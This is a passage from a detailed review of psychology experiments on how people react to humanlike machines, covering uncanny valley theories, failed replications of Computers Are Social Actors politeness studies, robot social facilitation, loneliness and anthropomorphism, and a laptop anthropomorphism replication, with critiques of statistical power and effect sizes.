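In 2021, Diel and MacDorman had 136 online participants rate 50 pictures, five of each of ten kinds, and checked which theories predicted the results. Several kinds relied on the Thatcher illusion, in which turning the eyes and mouth upside down makes a face look grotesque. The team did this to human and cat faces, and did the same to the doors and windows of houses. The other pictures included distorted faces, faces with severe disfigurements, diseased body parts, and greebles, computer-made objects that most people have never seen.

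Turning features upside down raised eeriness by 49 points out of 100 for people, 31 for cats and 13 for houses. Distorted faces were 55 points eerier than normal ones. Greebles were 27 points eerier than familiar things. In all, the team tested nine such effects:

| Theory | Source of the unease | Effects predicted, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Configural processing | familiar features in the wrong arrangement | 8 |
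| Atypicality, stronger for humanlike things | unusual features | 8 |
| Threat avoidance | signs of disease or danger | 7 |
| Atypicality, general | unusual features | 6 |
| Perceptual mismatch, two versions | features that clash | 6 each |
| Category uncertainty about human or living things | doubt about what something is | 5 |
| Novelty avoidance | things outside any known category | 5 |
| Mate selection | signs of low fertility or fitness | 5 |
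| Psychopathy avoidance | signs of false emotion or hostile motives | 5 |
| Category uncertainty, general | doubt about what something is | 3 |

According to the ninth theory, the effect comes from empathy with lifeless things. The team tested this separately with a questionnaire and found that more empathetic people did not rate the pictures as eerier (*r* = −0.07). The questionnaire did not test Gray and Wegner's theory, which is about the feelings people attribute to a machine, not how empathetic people are.

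Diel and MacDorman warn that the scores are partly arbitrary, because they depend on which hypotheses and pictures the researchers choose. They also note that a low score doesn't refute a theory, since different pictures may be eerie for different reasons.

Another weakness is that all nine effects were significant. No theory could lose a point by predicting an effect that didn't appear, so each score is only the number of effects that the team judged the theory to predict. A theory that every unusual picture is eerie, and eerier the closer its subject is to human, would have scored nine out of nine. The ranking therefore favours broad theories over precise ones. A fairer test would include pictures that some theories predict will be eerie and others predict won't be, and would penalise wrong predictions in either direction.

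None of the pictures showed a robot or an android, so the study is better evidence about reactions to odd pictures in general than about reactions to humanlike machines. Someone can believe that category confusion explains reactions to androids without believing that it explains disgust at a diseased hand, yet the theory's failure to predict that disgust counted against it.

The same kind of change disturbed people most in human faces, less in cats and least in houses. Configural processing could explain this: people learn to see a familiar thing as a whole arrangement, and with practice they become more sensitive to small errors in it. Almost everyone has more practice with human faces than with cats or houses. This would also explain why mismatched features had a clear effect on human faces but none on objects in the 2016 study. However, houses did become somewhat eerier in the 2021 study,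 so a human or animal form seems to strengthen the reaction without being necessary for it.

### Brain recordings and a model of surprise

The explanations also differ in how quickly the unease should arise. If it comes from clashing features, it could begin as soon as the brain processes the image, whereas reflecting on whether a machine has feelings would presumably take longer. *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks* reports two experiments that examined timing by recording electrical activity from the scalp. In one, 29 people sorted pictures of humans, androids and mechanical robots. In the other, another 30 people sorted real faces, Halloween masks and silicone masks realistic enough to pass for skin.

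The researchers trained a computer program to tell from the recordings which of two kinds of picture a person was seeing, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program's accuracy peaked at 62% for telling humans from androids and 76% for telling real faces from silicone masks. In both experiments, it did better than chance about 100–200 milliseconds after the picture appeared and again at around 600 milliseconds. The researchers attribute the early difference in the recordings to simple properties of the images, and suggest that the later one may correspond to the feeling of unease.

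Nobody has tested that suggestion. The researchers did not check whether people with a stronger late signal felt more uneasy, and left this to future work. At 600 milliseconds, the program may instead have been detecting participants' decisions or their preparation to move a finger. Participants pressed one button for humans and another for everything else, and in the first experiment they took about 800 milliseconds to respond to humans and androids. If later research linked unease to a signal in the first 200 milliseconds, slow reflection about minds could hardly be the cause. If unease were linked only to the later signal, all three explanations would remain possible.

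The reaction times are more informative for now. People took an average of 809 milliseconds to classify androids and 803 to classify humans, although they were somewhat less accurate with androids. In separate ratings, they liked the androids least. If the effort of classifying a face caused the dislike, they should have disliked the humans about as much.

Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, try to combine category confusion and mismatch in one mathematical model. The model's observer expects robots and humans to have certain levels of human-likeness, and dislikes whatever is surprising under those expectations. For a figure with human-likeness *y*, affinity under category *c* (robot or human) is the logarithm of how probable *y* is in that category:

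*A*<sub>c</sub>(*y*) = −½ ln(2π*v*<sub>c</sub>) − (*y* − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)² / (2*v*<sub>c</sub>)

Here *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the typical human-likeness for the category, and *v*<sub>c</sub> is the variance the observer expects, including any blur in what they see. The second term grows as the figure departs from what is typical. Overall affinity is the average for the two categories, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is:

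*A*(*y*) = P(robot | *y*) × *A*<sub>robot</sub>(*y*) + P(human | *y*) × *A*<sub>human</sub>(*y*)

In their main example, a typical robot is at 0 and a typical human at 10. The variance is 12 for robots and 3 for humans, because people vary less in how human they look. The formulas then give these values:

| Human-likeness | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the figure is human | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 38% | 94% | 99% |
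| Affinity | −2.16 | −2.54 | −3.84 | −2.31 | −1.51 |

The curve's valley is lowest at about 6. At that point the model's observer is seriously unsure what the figure is, but participants in the 182-face study almost always classified the most disliked faces as robots. Stretching or squeezing the human-likeness scale wouldn't remove this difference, because the difference is in how the faces were classified. So the part of the model based on categories alone, at least with these values, has the same problem as the category-confusion explanation.

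A second version of the model adds movement. In this version, affinity also falls with (*y*<sub>a</sub> − *y*<sub>m</sub>)², the squared difference between how human a figure looks and how human its movement is. This mismatch could make people dislike figures they classify easily, but Honda and colleagues have only simulated this effect.

Their experiment tested the first version. Thirty-three people rated the familiarity of morphs between robot and human faces, and the ratings dipped in the middle. Blurring the morphs made the dip shallower, as the model predicts, because an observer who sees less detail should be less surprised. But blurring also hides the faults that morphing creates, so the change may be due more to hiding those faults than to reducing surprise.

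The researchers also blurred the picture of the robot that people saw before each morph, to give them a vaguer idea of a robot. The model predicts that this should lower ratings for robot-like faces and raise ratings for faces in the middle. Ratings were lower overall, and the rise in the middle did not appear. Honda and colleagues count three of their four predictions as supported, including the one about robot-like faces. But the blur's effect did not differ significantly between robot-like faces and the others (*p* = 0.40), so the support for that prediction is weak.

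Researchers could test the model more rigorously by combining humanlike and mechanical bodies with humanlike and mechanical movement, then asking people to classify each figure and rate how eerie it seemed. If people found the mismatched figures eerie but classified them easily, mismatch would be enough to cause the unease. If they found only the figures they struggled to classify eerie, category confusion would be worth reconsidering as a cause.

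## Do people apply social manners to computers and robots?

The theory that Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) deals with how people behave towards machines, including ones with no face or voice, whereas research on the uncanny valley deals with how machines look. CASA holds that small social cues are enough to make people treat a computer by the rules they use with one another. For example, people usually give more weight to praise from others than to self-praise. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports that experienced computer users applied the same rule when they judged how computers had performed, and treated different voices as different agents.

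The best-known statement of the theory is *The Media Equation* (1996), in which the Stanford researchers Reeves and Nass drew on 35 studies to argue that people respond to computers and television much as they do to real people and places. Their explanation is that for almost all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed to evolve a way to tell social behaviour from an imitation of it. They add that people can remind themselves that a computer is a machine, but this takes effort, and people tend not to do it when tired or busy. They made no exception for experts: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media."

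If people respond socially to computers because of how brains evolved, thirty years of using computers should not change that response. Heyselaar cites this argument as a main reason nobody had directly repeated the founding experiment.

Reeves and Nass also designed new experiments by taking a published rule about how people treat one another, replacing "person" with "computer", and rerunning the original experiment with a machine. This method produces clear predictions, but it relies on the rule being true of people.

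### The tutor that praised itself

The most famous use of the recipe began with a rule of politeness. If a mayor asks voters how she is doing, they will probably say something kind, but they are more likely to be frank with a pollster. Reeves and Nass predicted that people would also be kinder to a computer that asked about itself. Nass and two colleagues published the result in 1994, and Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) described it in more detail, along with a second experiment that used voices.

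Each participant worked alone with a computer that showed only text and buttons:

1. The computer presented 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It supposedly chose them to suit what the participant already knew, but everyone saw the same 20.
2. It set a multiple-choice test with 12 questions.
3. It told every participant that 8 answers were correct, and praised its own teaching.
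4. The participant rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". Some did this on the same computer, some on an identical computer elsewhere and some on paper.

The researchers kept the tutor as impersonal as they could. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and did not use the participant's name. It also praised itself, which made the polite answer obvious.

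According to Heyselaar, each condition had 10 people. The combined rating averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, with a *t* of 3.5. The *t* statistic is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, and with equal groups of *n* people it converts to an effect size as follows:

*d* = *t* × √(2/*n*) = 3.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 1.6

That difference is very large. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had answered on the same computer would give the higher rating about 87% of the time. All the participants told Reeves and Nass that they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer, which Reeves and Nass took as evidence that the politeness was unconscious. But people who hadn't been polite would also deny it, so the denials support that conclusion only if the difference in ratings was real.

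Because the groups were small, the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 2.6. If the true effect was 0.5, which is respectable for social psychology, an experiment with 10 people per group had less than a 20% chance of detecting it. The observed *d* had to exceed about 0.94 to be significant, so any significant result would have made a true effect of 0.5 look nearly twice its size or larger.

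The paper questionnaire adds less support than it seems to. People who rated the computer on paper were also less positive than those who answered on the computer itself. But in the 1999 version, the paper group and the second-computer group were both compared with the same ten people. If those ten happened to be generous raters, both differences would appear. The accounts also differ: Reeves and Nass describe 22 people, a second computer across the room and a separate repeat with paper, whereas Heyselaar describes three groups of ten and a second computer in the next room. These may be different experiments or different descriptions of the same one, so it is hard to say how many independent experiments found the effect.

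No participant had a human tutor, so the experiment did not measure how the same students would have responded to a self-praising one. Reeves and Nass still concluded that the students treated the computers as they would treat people.

### The repeat in 2022

Heyselaar repeated the experiment at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts, the same style of text-only tutor and an ordinary desktop computer. Of the 132 participants, mostly students in their early twenties, 74 rated the tutor on the computer it had run on and 58 on an identical one in the next room.

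| | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two computer groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on the other computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Effect size *d* | about 1.6 | −0.03 |
| Spread of answers, same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers, other computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The spread of answers matters because polite answers should vary less than honest ones. The original participants gave more uniform answers on the same computer, as Reeves and Nass had predicted. In the repeat, the spread did not differ significantly either.

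The 95% confidence interval for the new effect runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original. It also excludes a *d* of about 0.7, the "small telescopes" threshold for an original study with ten people per group, so the replication failed by that test.

A small effect is still possible. The replication had about 80% power to detect a *d* of 0.5, but only about 40% for 0.3 and 20% for 0.2. Testing reliably for an effect of 0.2 would take nearly 800 people. Politeness that weak might matter to a company that surveys thousands of customers, but it would be too slight to notice in one person's behaviour.

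Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected. If participants thought the first computer could see what they typed on the second, they may have been polite on both. The averages are compatible with this, because ratings on the same computer hardly changed between the two studies, while ratings on the other computer rose to match them. However, different students rated different machines thirty years apart, so comparing the raw averages proves little.

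The paper questionnaire would have helped here, because few people would expect their answers on paper to reach the tutor. If people had been polite on both computers, their ratings on paper should have been lower. Heyselaar left this condition out because answering on paper differs from answering on a screen in other ways. That is a fair reason, but it removed the most convenient check on the connected-computers explanation. Another check would have been to ask participants afterwards whether they thought the machines shared information.

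### Did the politeness fade?

Heyselaar concludes that the effect was real in the early 1990s and has since worn off. The original participants used computers daily, but mainly for email and word processing. A computer that taught and tested them, then praised its own performance, was new to them, and people often react more warmly to new technology. Heyselaar cites robot tutors whose advantage over ordinary teaching shrank after three weeks, and a chatbot that users liked less over a similar period.

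The rival explanation is that the original result was inflated or due to chance. Chance alone does not explain it well. If there was no effect, a *t* of 3.5 or more in the predicted direction would occur about once in 800 experiments, and if the true *d* was 0.5, about once in 45. The original and the repeat also differ by more than sampling error would normally produce. Taken at face value, this favours a real change.

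But the numbers can be taken at face value only if the researchers would have published the original study whatever it showed and had fixed their analysis beforehand. Nobody preregistered studies of this kind in the early 1990s. The researchers could have combined the ratings on about 20 adjectives in several ways, and the politeness study was one of dozens in the same programme. There is no evidence that Nass and his colleagues selected favourable results, but the possibility of such selection is a reason to trust small studies from that period somewhat less.

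The second experiment in the 1999 article, with 30 people and spoken instructions, also succeeded. This is evidence for the effect, but repeated success with groups of ten means that either the effect was very large in the early 1990s or the published results are more consistent than they should be. With a true *d* of 0.5, two such experiments would both find a significant difference between the two computers only about 3% of the time. For an even chance that both would succeed, the true *d* would have to be about 1.2.

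The replication cannot distinguish between these explanations because Heyselaar tested one kind of machine at one time, and would have found no difference whether the effect had faded or had never existed.

Heyselaar cites other studies of social responses to machines to argue that the effect appears when the technology is new. It appeared with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text-based chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021. However, nobody measured how new the participants found these machines. Robots are classed as new in 2016 and familiar in 2021, and the main reason to draw the line between those years is that the results changed. According to its title, the 2003 article was about web surveys and automated telephone surveys, so it is a poor example of a chatbot that had lost its novelty.

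Another social rule is that people return favours. In a 1997 study by B. J. Fogg, people did more for a computer that had helped them. *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) repeated part of that study with psychology students in Utah. A computer advised each student on which items to keep after an imagined plane crash in a desert. The helpful version seemed to search a large database, gave relevant advice and awarded a score of 47 out of 50. The unhelpful version gave useless facts and a score of 13. The computer then asked the student to help improve its software by ranking colours by brightness, and the student could stop at any time. Each set of colours the student ranked counted as one favour.

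The helpful computer did not get significantly more favours. More agreeable students did fewer favours for it, although CASA would predict the opposite. With 54 people, the study had 80% power only for effects of about *d* = 0.8 or larger. The team also excluded seven students who did an exceptionally large number of favours, and did not report which computer those students had used. If most of them had used the helpful one, excluding them could have hidden the effect. The study therefore doesn't show that the reaction had disappeared by 2012.

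The claim that people are polite to desktop computers did not replicate. This casts doubt on the broader claim that everyone responds socially to computers whatever their experience. That is true even if the effect once existed and has since faded, because an evolved reaction would not wear off within a generation. The main way to defend the broader claim is to show that the participants in 2022 were polite to both computers.

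### Phones, websites and robots

Other researchers have tried the politeness experiment on newer machines. Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website on which people gave their ratings. Carolus and colleagues (2018) used smartphones. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) ran the robot experiment that FORRT's online atlas lists as a failed retest. The atlas took that verdict from the paper's abstract, and it omits the other two studies and Heyselaar's repeat.

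| Study | Machine | People | Effect of answering on the same device, against another device (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nass, Moon and Carney | desktop computer | 20 | about 1.6 |
| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | desktop computer | 72 | not significant |
| Carolus and colleagues | smartphone | 108, in three groups | close to zero |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | robot | 72 | 0.41 for liking, 0.07 for quality of the conversation (neither significant) |
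| Heyselaar | desktop computer | 132 | −0.03 |

Heyselaar nevertheless counts the website and smartphone studies among those that found a CASA effect, because each found a positive effect in another comparison. People rated a website more favourably on the site itself than on a different one (*d* = 0.49), and a borrowed phone more favourably on that phone than on their own (*d* = 0.57). The website result suggests that people may now direct their manners at the software rather than the computer it runs on. If so, moving to the next room would make no difference in Heyselaar's experiment, because the same program asked the questions there. This is a reasonable idea to test in a new study, but it came after the result, and the confidence interval for the website effect is wide, from 0.02 to 0.96.

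A simpler explanation for the phone result is that people may be franker on a device they own because it feels more private. The difference disappeared when participants rated the borrowed phone on another unfamiliar phone, the condition that most closely matches the original design.

In the robot experiment, students at a German military university chatted for about 90 seconds with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid controlled by a hidden operator, about topics such as favourite colours and pets. The students then answered questions about Pepper, asked by Pepper itself, the smaller humanoid NAO or a tablet. Their liking for Pepper averaged 3.05 out of 5 when Pepper asked the questions, 2.78 with NAO and 3.09 with the tablet.

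If students were being polite to Pepper, they should have rated it highest when it asked them itself, but the ratings collected on the tablet were just as high. The difference between the two robots was in the predicted direction, though, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.88. That range includes a fairly large effect, so "failed" is too strong a label for this comparison. Pepper also asked about "robot 1" rather than "me", which may have weakened any sense that its feelings were at stake. And because the students spoke their answers aloud for a recording, they may have been trying to be polite to the researchers in every condition.

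### Does a robot count as company?

Politeness is one sign that someone is treating a machine as a social partner. Psychologists also test whether a robot's presence changes how quickly or how well people do certain tasks, as another person's presence does.

*The influence of the Japanese waving cat on the joint spatial compatibility* (Puffe, Dittrich and Klauer, 2017) explains the joint Simon task. When people press a left key for green and a right key for red, they respond faster to green if it appears on the left, even though its position is irrelevant. This is the Simon effect. It usually disappears when a person has only one key and responds only to green, but it returns when a second person sits beside them and responds to red. The original explanation was that people automatically keep their partner's task in mind as well as their own.

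Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020), in *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*, paired people with a robot in Germany, the American Midwest and a region on the border between Mexico and the United States. They built shared software so that NAO would behave identically in every laboratory, which removes a common excuse for failed replications. The effect appeared at all three sites, a rare success for a finding about robots.

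It is less clear that the effect is social. In *The (Not So) Social Simon Effect*, Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2013) argued that anything noticeable enough can produce it by giving people a reference point, so they start to think of their own key as the one on the right. They got the effect with a waving cat figurine, a clock and a ticking metronome, but not with a silent metronome. Keeping a partner's task in mind is unlikely to explain these results, since the objects had no task.

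Puffe and colleagues tested which features of the cat mattered. In a task with sounds, the cat produced the effect only when it made a noise. In a task with pictures, it did not produce the effect at all. Another team had also found the effect with sounds but not with pictures. So objects can replace a human partner, but only under some conditions, and a robot might still add something that a cat does not. To test this, researchers could compare NAO with an object that moves and makes as much noise, on the same task. The finding has held up as a description of reaction times, but until that comparison is made, it is weak evidence that people treat the robot as a partner.

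The other task concerns social facilitation, the idea that people do easy tasks faster and hard tasks worse when someone is watching. An earlier study found that people did better at several tasks when a robot or a human watched than when they were alone, and concluded that people regard robots as social beings. In *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) planned to compare the robots NAO and Pepper as observers. They first checked whether a human observer had an effect.

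In the team's first attempt, 45 students matched up to 200 coloured shapes on a tablet and answered questions about a recorded story, either alone or with an observer in the room. The observer made no significant difference to speed, accuracy, persistence or memory. For the second attempt, the team moved the observer closer and made cheating profitable. Thirty-one people earned 20 pence for each sum they got right, and a supposed software fault showed them each answer in advance. They apparently cheated on 24% of the sums with an observer present and 22% when alone. Because the human observer had shown no effect to compare with a robot's, the team never ran the robot conditions.

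These null results are weak evidence about social facilitation. Irfan and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis that found average effects between 0.03 and 0.36. Even if the true effect were at the top of that range, the first attempt would have had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it, and the second an even lower chance. In the second attempt, people working alone also reported feeling *more* observed than those with an observer, so being in an experiment may itself have felt like having company.

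The study is more useful as a warning about the method behind CASA. If Irfan and colleagues had tested only a robot and found no effect, they might have concluded that people don't treat robots socially, even though a human observer would have made no difference either. The same applies to Heyselaar's experiment, since Dutch students in 2022 might have been just as frank with a human tutor who had boasted about the lesson.

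### Pupils and robot faces

A study of pupil size reached the most positive conclusion about the theory. In *Pupillary Responses to Robotic and Human Emotions*, Reuten, van Dam and Naber (2018) showed 40 Dutch students still pictures of eight robots and eight people with happy, neutral, sad, angry or fearful expressions. They removed hair, colour and background from the pictures and matched them for brightness, because light also changes pupil size.

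Participants' pupils widened more for negative expressions than for happy or neutral ones, and the pattern was similar for robots and people. The correlation between each participant's responses to robot and human expressions peaked at only about 0.30, but correlations between responses to different human faces were no higher. The researchers concluded that the study confirmed the media equation.

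The matched pictures make this a careful study of faces, but its conclusion goes well beyond that. Each correlation used only four or five expressions, and the lack of a significant difference between robots and people doesn't prove that the responses were equal. The researchers also left out the 22% of trials in which participants misread the emotion, though they report similar results with those trials included. Most importantly, the media equation says that people react to media as they do to real life, but participants saw only pictures in both conditions, never a live face. The study does support the claim that people's pupils respond to a fearful expression even on a machine, but someone can have that response to a drawing without feeling any duty to be polite to it.

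### Habit and belief

People often say "please" to a chatbot. They may do so because they always write that way, because they think it has feelings, or because they hope for a better answer. CASA predicts only the first reason. Reeves and Nass insisted that their participants knew computers have no feelings. Nass and Moon later rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation and described politeness to computers as an "overlearned" behaviour, one practised so much that people do it without thinking.

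Another possible explanation is that people are being polite to whoever wrote the program. Reeves and Nass pointed out that the participants who used two computers all assumed the same programmer was behind both, so politeness towards the programmer should have raised the ratings on both machines. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) gave people identical sessions but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, so people who think they are using a computer are probably not thinking of a programmer. But this doesn't show that they treat the computer as a person, because the groups would also have responded differently if people treated the computer as a tool.

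If people are polite to machines out of habit, they should be more polite when they are tired or distracted, and their politeness should depend little on whether they think the machine can feel. If they are polite because they believe it can feel, those who attribute more feelings to it should be more polite, and telling people that it has none should make them less so. The politeness experiments described here did not vary how distracted people were or what they believed about the machine's feelings. Their null results count against both explanations for the machines they tested, but don't show which one would apply to a machine that people did treat politely.

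None of these experiments used a chatbot built on a large language model, which converses far more like a person than a 1990s text tutor did. Researchers could adapt the original design by having a chatbot teach a short lesson and praise itself, then asking for ratings in the same conversation, in a new conversation with a differently named chatbot, or on paper. Having a human tutor teach the same lesson by text would show how much politeness to expect between people. Researchers would also need to ask whether participants thought the two chatbots shared information, since people may find it even harder to see two chat windows as separate than two desktop computers. With about 400 people in each group, the study could detect an effect size as small as 0.2.

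## Do loneliness and humanlike design change how people see a product?

CASA predicts that social cues affect more or less everyone, but another influential theory predicts differences between people. In 2007, the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues proposed that people see more human qualities in things when they lack human company, because a pet or gadget that seems to have a mind can partly make up for that lack. Marketing researchers have made the related claim that people judge a humanlike product the way they judge a person, which changes their choices. The best-known study of loneliness and gadgets was very small, and the study of humanlike products that Data Colada retested had only 101 participants.

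### Lonely people and their gadgets

Only the first of the three studies in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (Epley, Akalis and colleagues, 2008) was about gadgets. Participants filled in a three-question loneliness scale and rated how human some gadgets seemed. Lonelier people gave the gadgets higher ratings. Gizmodo's *Gadgets are not people* describes the materials in a later replication. The gadgets included Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away when it goes off, and Pillow Mate, a body-shaped pillow that its owner can program to give hugs. Participants judged, for example, whether Clocky had "a mind of its own".

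John Protzko, a reviewer whose comments appear in *Are loneliness and free will beliefs associated with anthropomorphism?* (Chambers, 2022), says that study had 20 participants. In a sample that small, a correlation is significant only if it is above about 0.44, which would be a strong link between a personality measure and an opinion about alarm clocks. If the true correlation were 0.2, the study would have had about a 13% chance of detecting it.

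Bartz and colleagues (2016), in *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism*, repeated the test with 178 people and found the association again. This is much better evidence, although a correlation of only 0.15 is enough for significance in a sample that size. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Thinking of Loved Ones Lessens Our Need to “Reconnect” Through Anthropomorphism*, attachment anxiety (worry that people close to you will reject or leave you) predicted the ratings more strongly than loneliness did. Many people with this worry are presumably lonely too, which may partly explain why loneliness predicted the ratings.

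A still larger retest mostly failed to replicate the finding. In *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024) questioned 885 people in the United States about gadgets, pets and supernatural beings, and found "weak-to-no empirical support" for a link with loneliness. Their study was a Registered Report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the team collected data, so the result could not affect their decision. The editor, Chambers (2024), classed the study as a non-replication in *Weak-to-no evidence for a positive link between loneliness and anthropomorphism*.

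With 885 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about ±0.07, so a result near zero rules out anything like the 0.44 that the first study needed for significance. It doesn't rule out a very weak link, which could also explain why the 2016 study found an effect. If the true correlation were 0.1, about a quarter of studies with 178 people would find a significant result. But loneliness would then account for only 1% of the variation in people's ratings, which is too little to support the usual claim.

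### Could the measure have hidden the link?

Protzko's biggest concern about the 2024 result was that participants saw so little humanness in the gadgets. The replicators agree in their *Reply to PCIRR S2 decision letter reviews #750* that many answers were at the bottom of the scale. They also found that the measures of anthropomorphism were only weakly related. They could not check whether the gadget ratings had been higher in 2008 because the original article did not report the averages. In the 2016 study, only 13% of people saw no human qualities in the gadgets, according to Vice's *Lonely people are more likely to see objects as humanlike*, but that figure doesn't show how human the others thought the gadgets were.

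When most people give the lowest answer, the ratings don't show how those people differ, which weakens any correlation. As a rough calculation, suppose the tendency to see gadgets as human follows a bell curve and correlates at 0.3 with loneliness, but the ratings only separate the top fifth of people from everyone else. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.21, which a study of 885 people would almost certainly detect. A true correlation of 0.1 would shrink to 0.07, and the study would have only about an even chance of detecting it. So a study this size could miss a weak link because of answers at the bottom of the scale, but it probably wouldn't miss a moderate one.

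The gadget ratings were also good enough to show that people saw fewer human qualities in gadgets they thought they could control. This fits another part of Epley's theory, that people treat things as human partly to make sense of them.

Another possible excuse is that the gadgets were out of date, since Xiao and colleagues used the original ones. If they had chosen newer gadgets, a critic could have said that the study was no longer a replication. Protzko calls this a trap for replicators. The replicators accept that either objection can be legitimate, but they point out that critics usually raise it after they know the result. They would rather compare many replications to see whether the age of the materials matters. A single study could also test this by asking the same people about Clocky and a current device. The 2016 result is some evidence against this excuse, since the link appeared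 eight years after the original study with at least some equally dated gadgets.

Studies of other devices have produced conflicting results. *College students' loneliness and mobile phone addiction* (2025) reports that lonelier students in China were more likely to treat their phones as human. In *Reducing Loneliness Among Aging Adults* (2021), a pilot study of people over 75 who lived alone, the lonelier participants were more likely to greet a voice assistant with friendly phrases. But people may greet a device out of habit or to break the silence, without thinking it has a mind. By contrast, Hedrih (2023), in *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots*, describes three studies in China in which people who felt more connected to others were more likely to see robots as human.

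The correlation between loneliness and seeing gadgets as human therefore did not replicate, in the sense that the best test found no link, or one too weak to matter. Because the 2016 replication succeeded, there may still be a weak link, or a stronger one between attachment anxiety and seeing gadgets as human.

### Making people feel lonely

To test whether loneliness causes people to see gadgets as human, researchers have to change how lonely people feel, because a correlation cannot show cause. Epley and colleagues did this in their second and third studies, but they measured belief in supernatural beings and descriptions of pets, not reactions to gadgets. They reported that people who were made to feel lonely believed more in beings such as God, and that a bad mood alone did not explain the results.

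*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (2026) correctly describes the experiments on induced loneliness as about agents such as God or angels. But *Older adults’ social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* (2026) states that both lasting and induced loneliness make people more likely to attribute human characteristics to things "such as pets and technological devices". The 2008 experiments don't support that claim for induced loneliness and devices. The broader theory also appears in research on chatbots, including *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025).

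*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* repeated one of the experiments on induced loneliness. According to a reviewer for Peer Community in Registered Reports, which organises reviews of such studies, the replication found insufficient evidence that people made to feel disconnected believed more in supernatural beings. Protzko gives the sample as 78 people. If they were split evenly between two groups, the study had 80% power only for effects of about *d* = 0.64 or larger, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

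Bartz and colleagues came closest to testing the causal claim with gadgets, but they reminded people of social connection instead of making them lonely. Participants asked to think about a close, supportive relationship saw fewer human qualities in the gadgets than those asked to think about an acquaintance. The result fits the theory, but it doesn't show that making people lonely would have the opposite effect. Thinking about a close relationship may also have improved participants' mood or made them less anxious, and either change could have affected their ratings.

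No one has yet properly tested whether feeling lonely makes people see gadgets as human. A good experiment would use current devices and several hundred people per group, and would put some groups in a good or bad mood in ways unrelated to companionship.

### Choosing between two laptops

People tend to form an overall impression of a person instead of assessing each trait separately. Huang, Wong and Wan (2019), in *The Influence of Product Anthropomorphism on Comparative Judgment*, predicted that shoppers would judge humanlike products the same way, and so would prefer the product that was better overall even if a competing product was better on more features.

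Huang and colleagues ran six experiments. In one of them, 101 online workers compared two imaginary laptops on price, disk capacity and screen resolution. The researchers varied which feature went with which row of stars:

| | Belio | Litek |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 2 stars | 3 stars |
| Another feature | 3 stars | 4 stars |
| The remaining feature | 5 stars | 2 stars |
| Total | 10 stars | 9 stars |
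| Features on which it wins | 1 | 2 |

Some participants read first-person descriptions of the laptops and were told to treat each laptop as a person introducing itself. The others read third-person descriptions. Everyone then rated their preference on a scale from 1 (Litek) to 9 (Belio). The average was 6.15 for the humanlike descriptions and 4.95 for the third-person ones (*p* = 0.027).

Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2020) ran two preregistered replications of this experiment and reported them in *Data Replicada #5*, a post on the blog Data Colada. They chose it because it was the only one of the six run on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Huang and colleagues gave them the original survey file and a list of 11,643 workers to exclude, because the effect might be weaker in people who had done similar studies. Simmons and Nelson then worried that excluding so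 many people had made their sample unusual, so they repeated the test on another platform, Prolific.

| Study | People | Effect on preference (*d*) | Effect on how human the laptops seemed (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 101 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Replication on Mechanical Turk | 562 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Replication on Prolific | 584 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Neither effect on preference was significant, and the combined effect was not significant either (*p* = 0.071). The combined estimate is a *d* of about 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.21. The interval excludes 0.3, the "small telescopes" threshold for an original study of 101 people, so the laptop result did not replicate. If the true effect is about 0.1, the original study had about an 8% chance of detecting it, and a study would need at least 3,400 people to detect it reliably.

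Huang and colleagues replied that both results were at least in the predicted direction. They suggested that the effect might have shrunk because online workers' answers had declined in quality, or because people's priorities when buying laptops had changed in the five years since their experiment.

The last column of the table helps test the first explanation, because careless participants should also have paid less attention to whether the laptops seemed human. On Mechanical Turk, the effect on how human the laptops seemed was about a third smaller than in the original, but the same proportional loss would have reduced the effect on preference only from 0.45 to about 0.29. On Prolific, the laptops seemed almost as human as in the original, yet preferences hardly changed.

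Changing priorities are not a convincing explanation either. Each feature was Belio's big advantage in some versions of the survey, so if people had generally come to care less about disk capacity, for example, that would have helped each laptop in some versions and hurt it in others. Such a change could still have made preferences less consistent, but it probably wouldn't have removed most of the difference between the two groups.

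### One sentence too many

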